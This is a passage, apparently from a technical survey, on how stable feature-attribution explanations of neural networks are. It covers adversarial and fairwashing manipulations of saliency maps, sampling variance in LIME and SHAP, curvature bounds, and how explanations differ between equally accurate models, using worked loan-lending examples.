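where Φ is the explanation and ξ its complexity. The score is the relative increase in complexity after randomisation. This avoids one of the faults that Binder and colleagues found, because a map that is pure noise for both networks is equally complex both times and scores about 0, where SSIM would have given it top marks. The same study also compares the explanation for the correct class with the explanation for a different class, which catches maps that look alike whatever the network is deciding.

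Deletion-style tests also remain common. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) includes one among its five metrics. It scores, from −1 to 1, how well the attributions match the change in the prediction when the tester perturbs each feature. In a taxonomy of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey trace many failures to choices that papers leave unstated, such as the baseline, the distribution a method samples from, or a modified backward pass. Stating such choices would help with test results too, since a deletion score is close to meaningless without the value used to replace the deleted feature.

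Some researchers now check whether the tests of explanations themselves work. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a new metric and tries it on null explanations, which carry no information about the model, and on real explanations corrupted by increasing amounts. A working metric should score the null explanations lowest and give the real ones lower scores as the corruption grows. The check covers 2,000 combinations of dataset, model type and train–test split, with four model types and 20 splits per dataset. The statistical tests count each dataset only once because its splits share most of their data. An auditor can do a similar check with little extra work by scoring a random explanation alongside the real one. If the random one scores as well, the test has not shown that the real one describes the model.

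## Measuring how far an explanation moves when the input barely changes

A stability test checks whether an explanation for one loan applicant also holds for very similar applicants. The tester keeps the network fixed, changes the input by an amount too small to matter, confirms that the predicted label is the same, and measures how far the explanation has moved. The change can be random, which resembles ordinary use, or the tester can search for the change that moves the explanation most.

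### Searching for the worst small change

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, wrote the worst-case search as an optimisation:

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted label for x and x + δ

Here I(x) is the explanation, with its scores made positive and divided by their sum so that they total 1. D measures how different two explanations are, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 8, no pixel value changes by more than 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

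D depends on the attacker's goal. The top-k attack lowers the total score of the k pixels that initially ranked highest. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass, the average position of its pixels weighted by score, as far as possible. A targeted attack raises the total score inside a region the attacker has picked.

The search is simple hill climbing. At each step it computes the gradient of D with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel value by 0.5 in the direction that increases D, and brings any value that is more than ε from the original back within that limit. After 300 steps it returns the intermediate picture with the largest D among those that kept the original label.

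There is one obstacle. If the explanation is itself a gradient, the search needs to know how that gradient changes from point to point, which is a second derivative. A relu network is made of flat pieces joined at kinks, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. Take the lender from the earlier example, whose score is 1 − relu(1 − x₁ − x₂). When the two features add up to 0.9, the gradient is (1, 1), and it stays (1, 1) for any tiny move. Nothing there tells the search that the gradient will drop to (0, 0) once the sum passes 1. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore swapped relu for a smooth approximation while computing the search direction:

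softplus_β(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

With β = 10, the lender's smoothed gradient at a sum of 0.9 is about 0.73 per feature, and it falls at a rate of about 2 as the sum grows, which gives the search a direction. Smoothing was used only to find the altered picture, which was then tested on the original relu network.

### Two measures, worked on five features

Most papers score the change with Spearman's rank correlation and the top-k intersection. Spearman's correlation ranks the features by score in each explanation and compares the ranks. If dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks and there are n features without ties, then

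ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 when two explanations order the features the same way, −1 when the order is reversed and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The top-k intersection is the share of the top k features that they have in common, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement.

| Feature | Score before | Score after | Rank before | Rank after | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
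| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 5 | 1 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 34, so ρ = 1 − 204/120 = −0.7. The top two features have changed from 1 and 2 to 5 and 3, so the top-2 intersection is zero. But the top-3 intersection is two thirds, because features 2 and 3 are in both lists. An overlap figure therefore means little without k, which the tester should ideally choose before seeing the results.

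Papers are also hard to compare because they use different variants of rank correlation. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) uses Kendall's tau, which is the number of feature pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. On photographs, it gave consistently lower values than Spearman's correlation and matched visual impressions better. In the table, 2 of the 10 pairs keep their order and 8 swap, so tau is −0.6. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021), which runs similar tests on text, replaces negative correlations with 0. The −0.7 would then count the same as an explanation unrelated to the first one, and the average would not show the reversal.

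Neither rank measure reflects how much the scores change. Suppose five scores go from (0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18) to the reverse. The rank correlation is −1, worse than in the table, although no score has moved by more than 0.04. The straight-line distance between the two lists is 0.06, compared with 0.54 for the table. Someone looking at a bar chart would hardly notice the difference, but an applicant who receives only a ranked list of reasons would get them in the opposite order.

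### What the attacks achieved

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked explanations of SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, on 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They tested plain gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. For all three methods, when every pixel value was randomly raised or lowered by 8, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 pixels ranked most important stayed in the top 1,000. The top-k and mass-centre attacks changed the explanations far more than random noise did, on both measures. None of the attacks changed the predicted label or had much effect on the network's confidence. Integrated gradients was the most resistant of the three methods.

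The 30% figure overstates how much the maps visibly change. A standard 224 × 224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated sets of 1,000 would share about 2%, and neighbouring pixels can replace one another in the set without a visible difference. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. The distance that the centre of mass moved agreed best with what people saw, and by that measure the mass-centre attack was the most effective. Their targeted attack shows the danger more clearly. In a photograph that the network correctly labelled as a trailer truck, the attack moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it.

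They also attacked explanations that point to training examples instead of pixels. Influence functions estimate how much the loss on a test picture would change if a given training picture had counted for more. The network was an Inception model with a final layer retrained on 1,000 pictures of roses and sunflowers, and it reached 97.5% accuracy on validation data. The attack changed each test picture in a single step, chosen to reduce the influence of its three most influential training pictures. Over 200 test pictures, with a change of size 8, an average of only 2 of the 5 most influential training pictures stayed in the top 5, and the influences before and after were essentially uncorrelated. The network classified one sunflower correctly with more confidence than before, but the most influential training pictures were now pink and red roses. Random noise had much less effect, leaving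 a rank correlation of about 0.8 between the influences before and after.

These attacks mostly scramble an explanation. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can also choose the whole map. They minimise

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

over the altered picture x′, where h is the explanation, hᵗ is the map the attacker wants, and g is the network's full output. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, and the second, weighted by γ, holds the output in place. They also needed softplus during the search and also tested the results on the relu network.

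Researchers tested six explanation methods on a VGG-16 classifier: gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, a variant of backpropagation that multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data. For each method, they altered 100 random ImageNet photographs, trying to make each one's explanation match that of a second random photograph. After a few thousand steps, the explanations closely resembled their targets for every method, while the altered photographs still looked like the originals. In one case, a picture of a dog had the explanation of a picture of a cat. Every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the network's output was on the order of 0.001. Results were comparable on three other networks and on CIFAR-10.

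Kindermans and colleagues had already produced an explanation that looked like a cat, but they had to adjust the network's first layer to do it. Dombrowski and colleagues altered only the picture, though they still needed gradients from inside the network, which a lender would have and a loan applicant normally would not. In later work, *eXIAA* (2025) builds its changes from pictures of the class that the network ranked second, and *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) attacks the explanations of models that combine images and text. Sarpong and Commey list the two original findings as an established result in their taxonomy, but they overstate it by saying that the change in the map can be made arbitrarily large, since scores that total 1 can change only by a limited amount.

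### Instability without an attacker

Most users of explanations will never meet an attacker, so ordinary variation matters more to them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how sharply an explanation φ changes around an input:

L(x) = the largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for any x′ within distance ε of x

This measure gives each input its own value, unlike the strict condition, which uses one fixed number L for all inputs. Tiny changes make no sense for categorical data, so there the comparison used only pairs of real test records.

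LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network on the same kind of two-dimensional data, their explanations varied considerably between some neighbouring points. Adding random noise to an MNIST digit barely changed the predicted probability but dramatically changed the explanations from LIME and occlusion. Gradient methods were more stable overall, but they sometimes failed too. Altering a photograph of a bull mastiff changed the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet produced a remarkably different gradient map.

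Part of LIME's poor result may come from random sampling rather than the change in input. LIME and the common SHAP estimators draw random samples, so they can give different explanations for the same input. If two runs on the same applicant differ by 0.05 and the neighbouring applicant is 0.01 away, the ratio above is 5 even if the average explanation is the same for both applicants. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) therefore treats agreement between repeated runs under the same conditions as a separate property. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures this agreement by running LIME several times and averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of runs.

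Repeated runs of an explanation method on the same input often disagree. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one record from a breast cancer dataset, classified by a random forest of 500 decision trees. The five selected features varied between runs, and even the top three changed order. *Green LIME* (2025) warns that a feature can count for the prediction in one run and against it in another. SHAP has the same weakness, because its estimators sample both the sets of features to test and the background rows that fill in for missing features. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) ran SHAP 20 times on one record with a budget of 200 samples and compared the sets of features with non-zero scores. Their average Jaccard overlap (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.74.

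Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe a loan applicant whom a network confidently refuses. One SHAP run attributes the refusal mainly to the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In a second run on the same network and the same application, the top three factors are savings, the checking account and credit history. A lender could easily send out either explanation, and the applicant would try to fix different things depending on which one arrived.

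How often repeated SHAP runs disagree depends heavily on the data. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times per record with 100 background rows, a number often used in SHAP's own tutorials. On a large dataset called Give Me Some Credit, with 10 features and a neural network, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. On two small datasets, the usual leading feature ranked first about 96–97% of the time. The straight-line distance between explanations failed to detect these changes on Give Me Some Credit, where it exceeded the paper's threshold for notable disagreement in about 0% of comparisons, while the top-3 overlap crossed its own threshold in 49%. High confidence in the prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation.

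In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ask how far down a feature ranking a reader can trust the order. They run a method 50 times on each record and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. A ranking is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features whose distributions are all separated by at least a chosen threshold. With random forests on four datasets, SHAP's k was at least as large as LIME's for between 74% and 100% of records. DiCE, which gets its scores from counterfactuals, sometimes did little better than random scores.

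On two of those datasets, SHAP gave practically identical scores every time, which seems to contradict Hwang and colleagues. Differences in set-up probably explain much of the gap. Hwang and colleagues drew new background rows for each run, whereas Conti and colleagues used large samples and gave LIME and SHAP a common background dataset. Fixing the background makes the runs agree, but a different background might have given different scores. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random rows with a summary made by clustering, the runs agreed much better with each other, but their explanations were often further from the one computed with all the training data.

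Setting the random seed has a similar effect, since the software then returns the same draw every time, which hides the variation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) takes a better precaution by measuring how much explanations vary between seeds and counting only larger changes as real. It also finds that LIME's goodness of fit stayed nearly constant while its scores changed, so a good fit does not remove the need to run LIME again.

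### Is the method or the network at fault?

When an explanation method gives different results on two runs with the same network and input, the fault lies with the method or the number of samples it used. It is much harder to identify the cause of a difference when the input has changed, even slightly.

Ghorbani and colleagues defend the methods they attacked. A gradient map shows how sensitive the network is to each pixel at one exact input. The attack changes the input, which changes the sensitivity, and the map correctly shows the new sensitivity. They attribute the instability to the network, whose sensitivities change abruptly over short distances because of its curvature and the number of its inputs. This defence holds for plain gradients. In the lender example, the gradients on either side of the kink differ, but both are correct.

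The defence is weaker for a method such as LIME, which is meant to describe a neighbourhood rather than a point. Two nearly identical inputs have nearly the same neighbourhood, so with enough samples their fits should usually be close. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) argues that most explanation methods are unstable, especially LIME and SHAP, even when the underlying model is robust. But "robust" here means only that the predictions stay stable, and in experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues, the gradients changed completely while the whole output stayed almost the same.

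Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Suppose an image classifier relies partly on background noise, and the noise it uses differs from picture to picture. A developer debugging the classifier needs to see the noisy pixels, but a scientist studying what the pictures show needs the features the model uses consistently, and may reasonably demand an explanation more stable than the model.

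Experiments that vary both the network and the explanation method suggest that stability depends on both. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared three chest X-ray networks, each with an AUC (a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two classes) above 99%. InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations under the attribution method LayerCAM, but under the closely related Grad-CAM++ its stability score fell by 17.3% and DenseNet201 ranked first. A company that reports results from only one method could therefore choose the one that favours its network.

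*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) blames the network more directly. The study perturbed texts and used occlusion to explain the predictions. The Jaccard overlap of the top five words was about 0.6 for BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, and between 0.85 and 0.89 for four newer ones from the Qwen and Llama families. The paper attributes this gap to architecture because LIME was also unstable on BERT, but that check covered only one model and one dataset. LIME was even less stable than occlusion, so the choice of method evidently mattered too.

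Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to measure the method's weakness separately. They object that a picture which looks similar to a person may not be similar to the network. For one picture, adding random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value made the network misclassify about half of the results, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. They therefore count x′ as similar to x only if

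|F_y(x) − F_y(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ρ

where F_y is the logit of the predicted class, meaning its raw score before conversion to a probability. Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ over such neighbours. Despite its name it concerns stability as defined here, and lower is better.

The neighbours come from a generative adversarial network trained separately for each picture, in which one network produces pictures and another is trained to tell them from the original. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) gives a related reason to avoid plain noise, which can push an input off the data manifold (the small region of possible inputs where real data lie) and make explanations look less stable than they would be on realistic inputs.

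Kiourti and colleagues then trained a good and a bad network on each of three datasets. The accuracies were 99.1% and 69% on MNIST, 83.9% and 56.9% on CIFAR-10, and 94.5% and 76.5% on chest X-rays. A measure that reflects only the explanation method should rank the methods in the same order for both networks. OSR did so on all three datasets, but an older measure, which takes the largest difference between an input's explanation and those of nearby training examples, did not. On CIFAR-10, the older measure ranked integrated gradients last for the good network and fourth for the bad one.

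A consistent ranking is weak evidence that OSR isolates the method. OSR uses raw scores, so a method whose scores are ten times as large gets an OSR ten times as high on any network, and differences in scale alone could keep the ranking consistent. The neighbours' outputs are also not very similar. The examples use δ = 5, and if the other logits don't change, a drop of 5 in the predicted class's logit divides its odds by about 148.

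The definition does not settle the original dispute either. Two of the lender's applicants just either side of the kink easily count as similar, so OSR would penalise the gradient method for correctly reporting the change in gradient. The pictures made by Dombrowski and colleagues would very probably count as similar too. OSR is less affected by such cases mainly because it averages over neighbours instead of looking for the worst one. Conti and colleagues describe an alternative, relative representation stability, which compares the change in the explanation with the change in the network's internal activations. This at least checks whether the network processed the two inputs in the same way, but it requires access to those activations.

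Kiourti and colleagues also compared stability with fidelity. To measure fidelity, they removed random sets of features and correlated the drop in the logit with each set's total attribution score. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, while integrated gradients and gradient times input were less stable but had higher fidelity. As in the constant-shift test, a method that ignored both the input and the network would get a perfect OSR, so a good OSR counts in a method's favour only if it has also passed a faithfulness test.

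## Why deep networks give unstable explanations

Two runs of LIME or SHAP on the same applicant can differ because of random sampling. Other instabilities come from the networks and their training. A gradient map can change when the photograph barely does, even though computing a gradient involves no sampling, and explanations of the same decision can differ between two networks with the same accuracy. These failures happen because a network's gradient can change direction sharply over a short distance, the training data leave the gradient undetermined in many directions, and many different networks fit the same data about equally well.

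### Curvature

When the input x changes by a small amount δ, the gradient of a smooth score S changes by approximately

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ H · δ

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient for feature i changes as feature j changes. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient is the same everywhere. For a relu network the formula, like the attacks, needs a smoothed copy, in which each kink becomes a short stretch with a large Hessian.

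Ghorbani and colleagues use the formula to argue that explanations become more fragile as inputs get larger. Their model is a single unit, S = g(wᵀx), where w is a list of weights and g a smooth non-linear function. Its gradient is g′(wᵀx) · w, and the change δ adds g″(wᵀx) · (wᵀδ) · w to it. Dividing the second by the first gives the relative change in each feature's score:

(wᵀδ) · g″(wᵀx) / g′(wᵀx)

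An attacker who may change each feature by at most ε makes wᵀδ largest by choosing δ = ε · sign(w). Then wᵀδ is ε times the L1 norm of w, the sum of its absolute weights. Ghorbani and colleagues treat the ordinary length of w as fixed, because training usually penalises large weights. If that length is 1 and all d weights are the same size, each weight is 1/√d and the L1 norm is √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 pixel values and about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. If the attacker chose the signs at random instead, the positive and negative terms would mostly cancel, and wᵀδ would typically be about ε however many features there are. This suggests why the attacks moved explanations so much further than random noise of the same size.

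The one-unit model cannot reproduce the attacks, though. Every feature's score changes by the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same. Once the scores are scaled to total 1, as in the attacks, the map does not change. If g is strictly increasing, fixing the output also fixes wᵀx, and therefore the gradient.

Two units are enough. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = softplus_β(x₁) + softplus_β(x₂)

where softplus_β is the smooth version of relu from the attacks, with a sharper bend for larger β. Its derivative at z is 1/(1 + e^(−βz)). Moving the input from (0.01, −0.01) to (−0.01, 0.01) only swaps the two terms, so the output is exactly the same.

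| β | Gradient before | Gradient after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) |
| 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) |
| relu | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

At β = 100, most of the credit moves from one feature to the other. The Hessian formula predicts a change of 0.39 in each score, and the true change is 0.46. At β = 1, the scores hardly change, but the ranking still reverses. A rank measure would therefore show a complete reversal in every row.

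In larger networks, the explanation and the prediction can also be sensitive to different changes in the input. Ghorbani and colleagues derive this for a network with one hidden layer whose units have perpendicular weight vectors. The change that moves the gradient furthest points along the weight vector of the unit where the score bends most, while the change that moves the score furthest combines the weight vectors of all the units. An attacker can therefore change the explanation a lot while barely changing the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues also measured the angle between the two directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and conclude that the two kinds of fragility can be orthogonal.

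The evidence for the effect of dimension is weaker. Explanations of CIFAR-10 pictures were more robust to the attacks than explanations of ImageNet photographs, as the √d argument predicts, but the two experiments differed in network as well as picture size.

### A bound on how far the gradient can turn

Dombrowski and colleagues turn the role of curvature into a theorem. All the inputs that receive the same score form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. If an attacker can swing the gradient round while holding the score fixed, the surface must bend sharply. Let n(x) = ∇g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖ be the gradient scaled to length 1, which leaves the relative importance of the features unchanged. For a network g with softplus_β in place of relu, and two nearby inputs p and q with the same score,

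‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

Here d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path from p to q within the surface, and λ_max is the maximum curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood. The constant C depends on the network's weights and the smallest gradient length nearby, which must be above zero. The inputs near p with that score must also form one connected piece.

The proof has four steps:

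1. Differentiating softplus_β twice gives β times a number no larger than 1/4. Applying the chain rule through all the layers then bounds the Hessian by β times a constant built from the sizes of the weight matrices.
2. The rate at which n turns as one moves along the surface is the Hessian, restricted to directions within the surface, divided by the length of the gradient.
3. The sharpest bend is therefore at most β times the constant from the first step, divided by the smallest gradient length.
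4. Adding up the turning along the shortest path gives at most the sharpest bend times the length of the path.

For the two-unit example at β = 100, the sharpest bend on the path is about 31 and the path is about 0.029 long, so the bound is about 0.9. The true change in n is 0.84.

The theorem is less informative about real networks. It gives an upper bound on how far an explanation can move but does not prove that any explanation moves that far. A relu network corresponds to an infinite β, which makes the bound infinite. C multiplies the sizes of the weight matrices across layers, and Ghorbani and colleagues warn that their own similar bound is rarely tight in practice. The theorem also covers only the gradient method, although the same attacks worked on other methods such as LRP.

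Two conditions make unstable explanations more likely. The first is a nearly flat score, where the gradient is short and C is large, so a small change in the gradient can greatly change its direction. The second is a path along the surface that is much longer than the straight line between the inputs, so two pictures that look almost identical may be far apart along the surface. The factor β suggests a remedy, which is to explain a smoother copy of the network.

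### Directions the data do not fix

Curvature concerns one network and two inputs. The gradient can also differ between two networks that give identical outputs everywhere on the data manifold. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, assume that this manifold is smooth and has d dimensions, inside a space with D dimensions, where d is much smaller than D. They prove that for any classifier g with bounded derivatives, and any target map, there is another classifier that

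- gives exactly the same output as g at every point of the data manifold, and so has the same training, validation and test error;
- has a gradient map whose mean squared difference from the target is at most d/D at every point of the manifold, once both maps have been rescaled so that every score lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

The idea behind the proof is simple. Near any point, choose coordinates so that x₁ to x_d run along the manifold and x_(d+1) to x_D run away from it. On the manifold the second group are all zero. Now define

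F(x) = g(x₁, …, x_d) + Σ vᵢ · xᵢ, summing over i from d + 1 to D

The added terms are zero on the manifold, so F gives the same outputs as g there. But the derivative of F in direction i is vᵢ, which can be any smooth function of position. Setting each vᵢ to the target's score makes D − d of the scores match exactly. The other d scores are each wrong by at most 1, so the mean squared error over all D scores is at most d/D. The hard part of the proof is joining these local constructions into one smooth function.

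Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures with 784 pixels each, gives a sense of the size of d/D. Anders and colleagues could reconstruct these pictures well from 30 directions around each one. That would make d/D about 0.04, or a typical error of up to 0.2 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. The coordinates in the proof are directions along and away from the data, not pixels. The outputs on real data fix the components along the data manifold, so a target map cannot be matched in those components where it differs from the original.

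Anders and colleagues illustrate this freedom with a loan model. The model takes an applicant's sex (1 for men, −1 for women) and income (scaled to between 0 and 1), and converts 0.9 · sex + 0.1 · income into a probability. The weights show that the model discriminates severely against women. The lender then adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Since 0.4 · income − tax is zero for every real applicant, the lender can add 1,000 times that quantity to the sum without changing any decision.

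| | Sex | Income | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Added weights | 0 | 400 | −1,000 |
| New weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |
| Original share of the total | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| New share of the total | 0.06% | 28.6% | 71.4% |

For a woman with an income of 0.5 who pays 0.2 in tax, the original sum is −0.9 + 0.05 = −0.85, and the new one is −0.9 + 200.05 − 200 = −0.85. Both models give her an approval probability of 30% and a man with the same income 72%. But the gradient of the new model, taken before the final conversion to a probability, puts almost all the weight on income and tax, and so does gradient times input.

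The weight on sex is still 0.9, because sex varies among real applicants and the data therefore fix its effect. The lender has only made the other weights so large that sex looks negligible beside them, and a bar chart scaled to total 100% would hide it. The trick also needs the tax rule to hold almost exactly. If the tax field is wrong by 0.001, the new model's sum moves by 1, more than half the effect of changing the applicant's sex. The data in this example are synthetic, and real tax records would rarely fit the rule this closely.

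For neural networks and curved data, Anders and colleagues could not write down the second model directly, so they trained it. They started from a copy of the original network and penalised differences between its outputs and the original's, and between its explanation maps and a target map shaped like the number 42. On test pictures from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the resulting maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) to the target of about 0.8. They report that accuracy changed by about 0.2%, which fits the first two datasets, but their own figures for CIFAR-10 show larger falls, from 92.47% to between 91.53% and 92.08%. The trained networks therefore match the theorem closely but not perfectly.

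Someone has to build such a network on purpose, and the discussion of fairness covers how a lender could use one to conceal discrimination. But ordinary training also leaves the gradient components that point away from the data undetermined. Anders and colleagues describe the values these components end up with as essentially random, and regard this as one reason why gradient maps look so noisy.

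### Gradients that softmax leaves free

A classifier with several classes has a further freedom that doesn't depend on where the data lie. The network first computes a logit fᵢ(x) for each class i, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function h(x) to every logit leaves every probability unchanged at every input, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(h(x)), which cancels. But the gradient of each logit changes by ∇h(x), and h can be any smooth function.

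Suppose a lender's network outputs the logits x₁ for approval and 0 for refusal. Adding 10x₂ to both logits doesn't change the approval probability, which still depends only on x₁. But the gradient of the approval logit is now (1, 10), so x₂ appears ten times as important as x₁ although it has no effect on any decision. An auditor could catch the tax trick by testing an applicant whose tax and income don't match, but no test of the probabilities could detect this change, because it doesn't alter any applicant's probability.

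The problem affects common practice because software usually computes explanations from logits. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates it on VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. In the altered network, heat maps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, whatever class the network assigned. The alteration did not affect heat maps computed after softmax. Explaining the probability, or the difference between two logits, removes the freedom to add h to every logit, because h cancels in both. The freedom to change the network's function away from the data manifold remains.

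Although logit gradients can be anything, in ordinary networks they often outline the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because the logits also act as an implicit model of the data. Up to a constant, fᵢ(x) can be read as the logarithm of how probable the picture x is among pictures of class i, so its gradient gives the direction that would make x more typical of that class. They tested the idea on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Training the network so that its implicit model fitted the data better made its gradients more structured and more useful as explanations, while making the fit worse had the opposite effect. In their main experiment, improving the fit also reduced accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%.

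On this account, a clear logit gradient may show what pictures of a class look like rather than how the network tells that class from others. Srinivas and Fleuret extend the point to deletion tests. A test that records the fall in the logit after pixels are removed measures how untypical the damaged picture has become under the same implicit model. They advise recording the change in probability or accuracy instead.

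### Equally accurate models

Even a lender that manipulates nothing has to choose among many models with nearly the same error. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, and the Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within some tolerance of the best. A small example shows how random starting weights can determine both the model and its explanation. Suppose features x₁ and x₂ always equal each other and the value to predict. The linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is perfect whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Because the features are equal, each step of gradient descent adds the same amount to both weights, so the difference between them never changes. Training that starts from (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and training that starts from (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8). Both models predict every record correctly, but judging by the weights, x₁ matters more in the first model and x₂ matters more in the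 second.

In this example, only the initial weights affect the final explanation. The order of the training records makes no difference, because each record moves both weights equally. Deep networks are more complicated, but Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, find something similar on tabular data. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness in each pool: the initial weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They computed explanations with gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP, and compared two networks only on inputs that both put in the same class. On three tabular datasets, the networks' top features generally overlapped least when the initial weights varied. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the three sources of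 randomness had more similar effects.

The models in a larger Rashomon set do not necessarily disagree more. In the same experiments, varying the initial weights often produced fewer near-optimal networks than varying the data order or dropout, but those networks disagreed more in their predictions. An auditor therefore cannot estimate how much explanations vary by counting near-optimal networks, and has to compare the explanations themselves.

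According to Apicella and colleagues, *Agree to Disagree* (2021) found that SHAP and integrated gradients explanations can vary significantly between networks with identical architectures, depending on the initial weights and the order of the training samples. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares different kinds of model instead of different training runs. It uses SHAP throughout and considers only cases where the models' predictions agree, but the attributions still differ according to the kind of model.

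Some studies compare variation from retraining with variation from the explanation method's own sampling. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) trained five recurrent networks for each of several university courses, changing only the random seed. The importance scores varied widely between the five networks. They varied much less when only the explanation method's seed changed, and hardly at all for two of the courses.

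Hwang and colleagues find that whether retraining the model or resampling SHAP's background data causes more disagreement between explanations depends on the dataset. They varied the training seed with the SHAP settings fixed, then varied the background sample with the model fixed. On German Credit and a diabetes dataset, with 988 and 392 records, retraining generally caused more disagreement, though not for every type of model. On two datasets of about 45,000 records, the background sample caused more. A plausible reason is that a small dataset rules out fewer models, so repeated training runs produce models that differ more. Apicella and colleagues cite similar earlier work, in which explanations within a Rashomon set became more consistent as the training data grew. A lender with a small dataset that runs SHAP many times on one model and averages the results may therefore remove only the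 smaller part of the variation.

The choice of distance measure, like the random seed, can be arbitrary and still change a model's explanations. Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation*, classified patients from brain data using two measures of the distance between patients. The two versions distinguished patients from healthy people about equally well, with AUCs of 0.825 and 0.826 on structural MRI scans and 0.709 and 0.718 on functional MRI. But their rankings of the brain regions only partly agreed. On functional MRI, each patient's ten nearest neighbours under one distance were also mostly different people from the ten nearest under the other. On EEG recordings, the two distances were almost equivalent, with a rank correlation of 0.98, and the explanations agreed better. These classifiers were support vector machines, so choosing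 among equally accurate models is a problem for explanations outside deep learning too.

Some patterns in explanations do persist across retraining, however. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) notes that individual heat maps vary with the training seed, but adds up the attributions within regions of the image and compares how different models rank those regions. For two image networks, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, most of the correlations between rankings were highly stable across seeds. A claim that a network relies on one corner of the image may therefore hold after retraining even if a claim about particular pixels does not.

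How much this instability matters depends on whether the claim is about one model or about the data. A lender's current model and a retrained one may use different features, so their explanations need not match. But a lender that retrains every month could give the same applicant a different reason each time for the same decision. A scientist who wants to know which brain regions are related to a disease cannot rely on a ranking that another equally accurate model would reverse.

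## Making explanations more stable, and what each remedy costs

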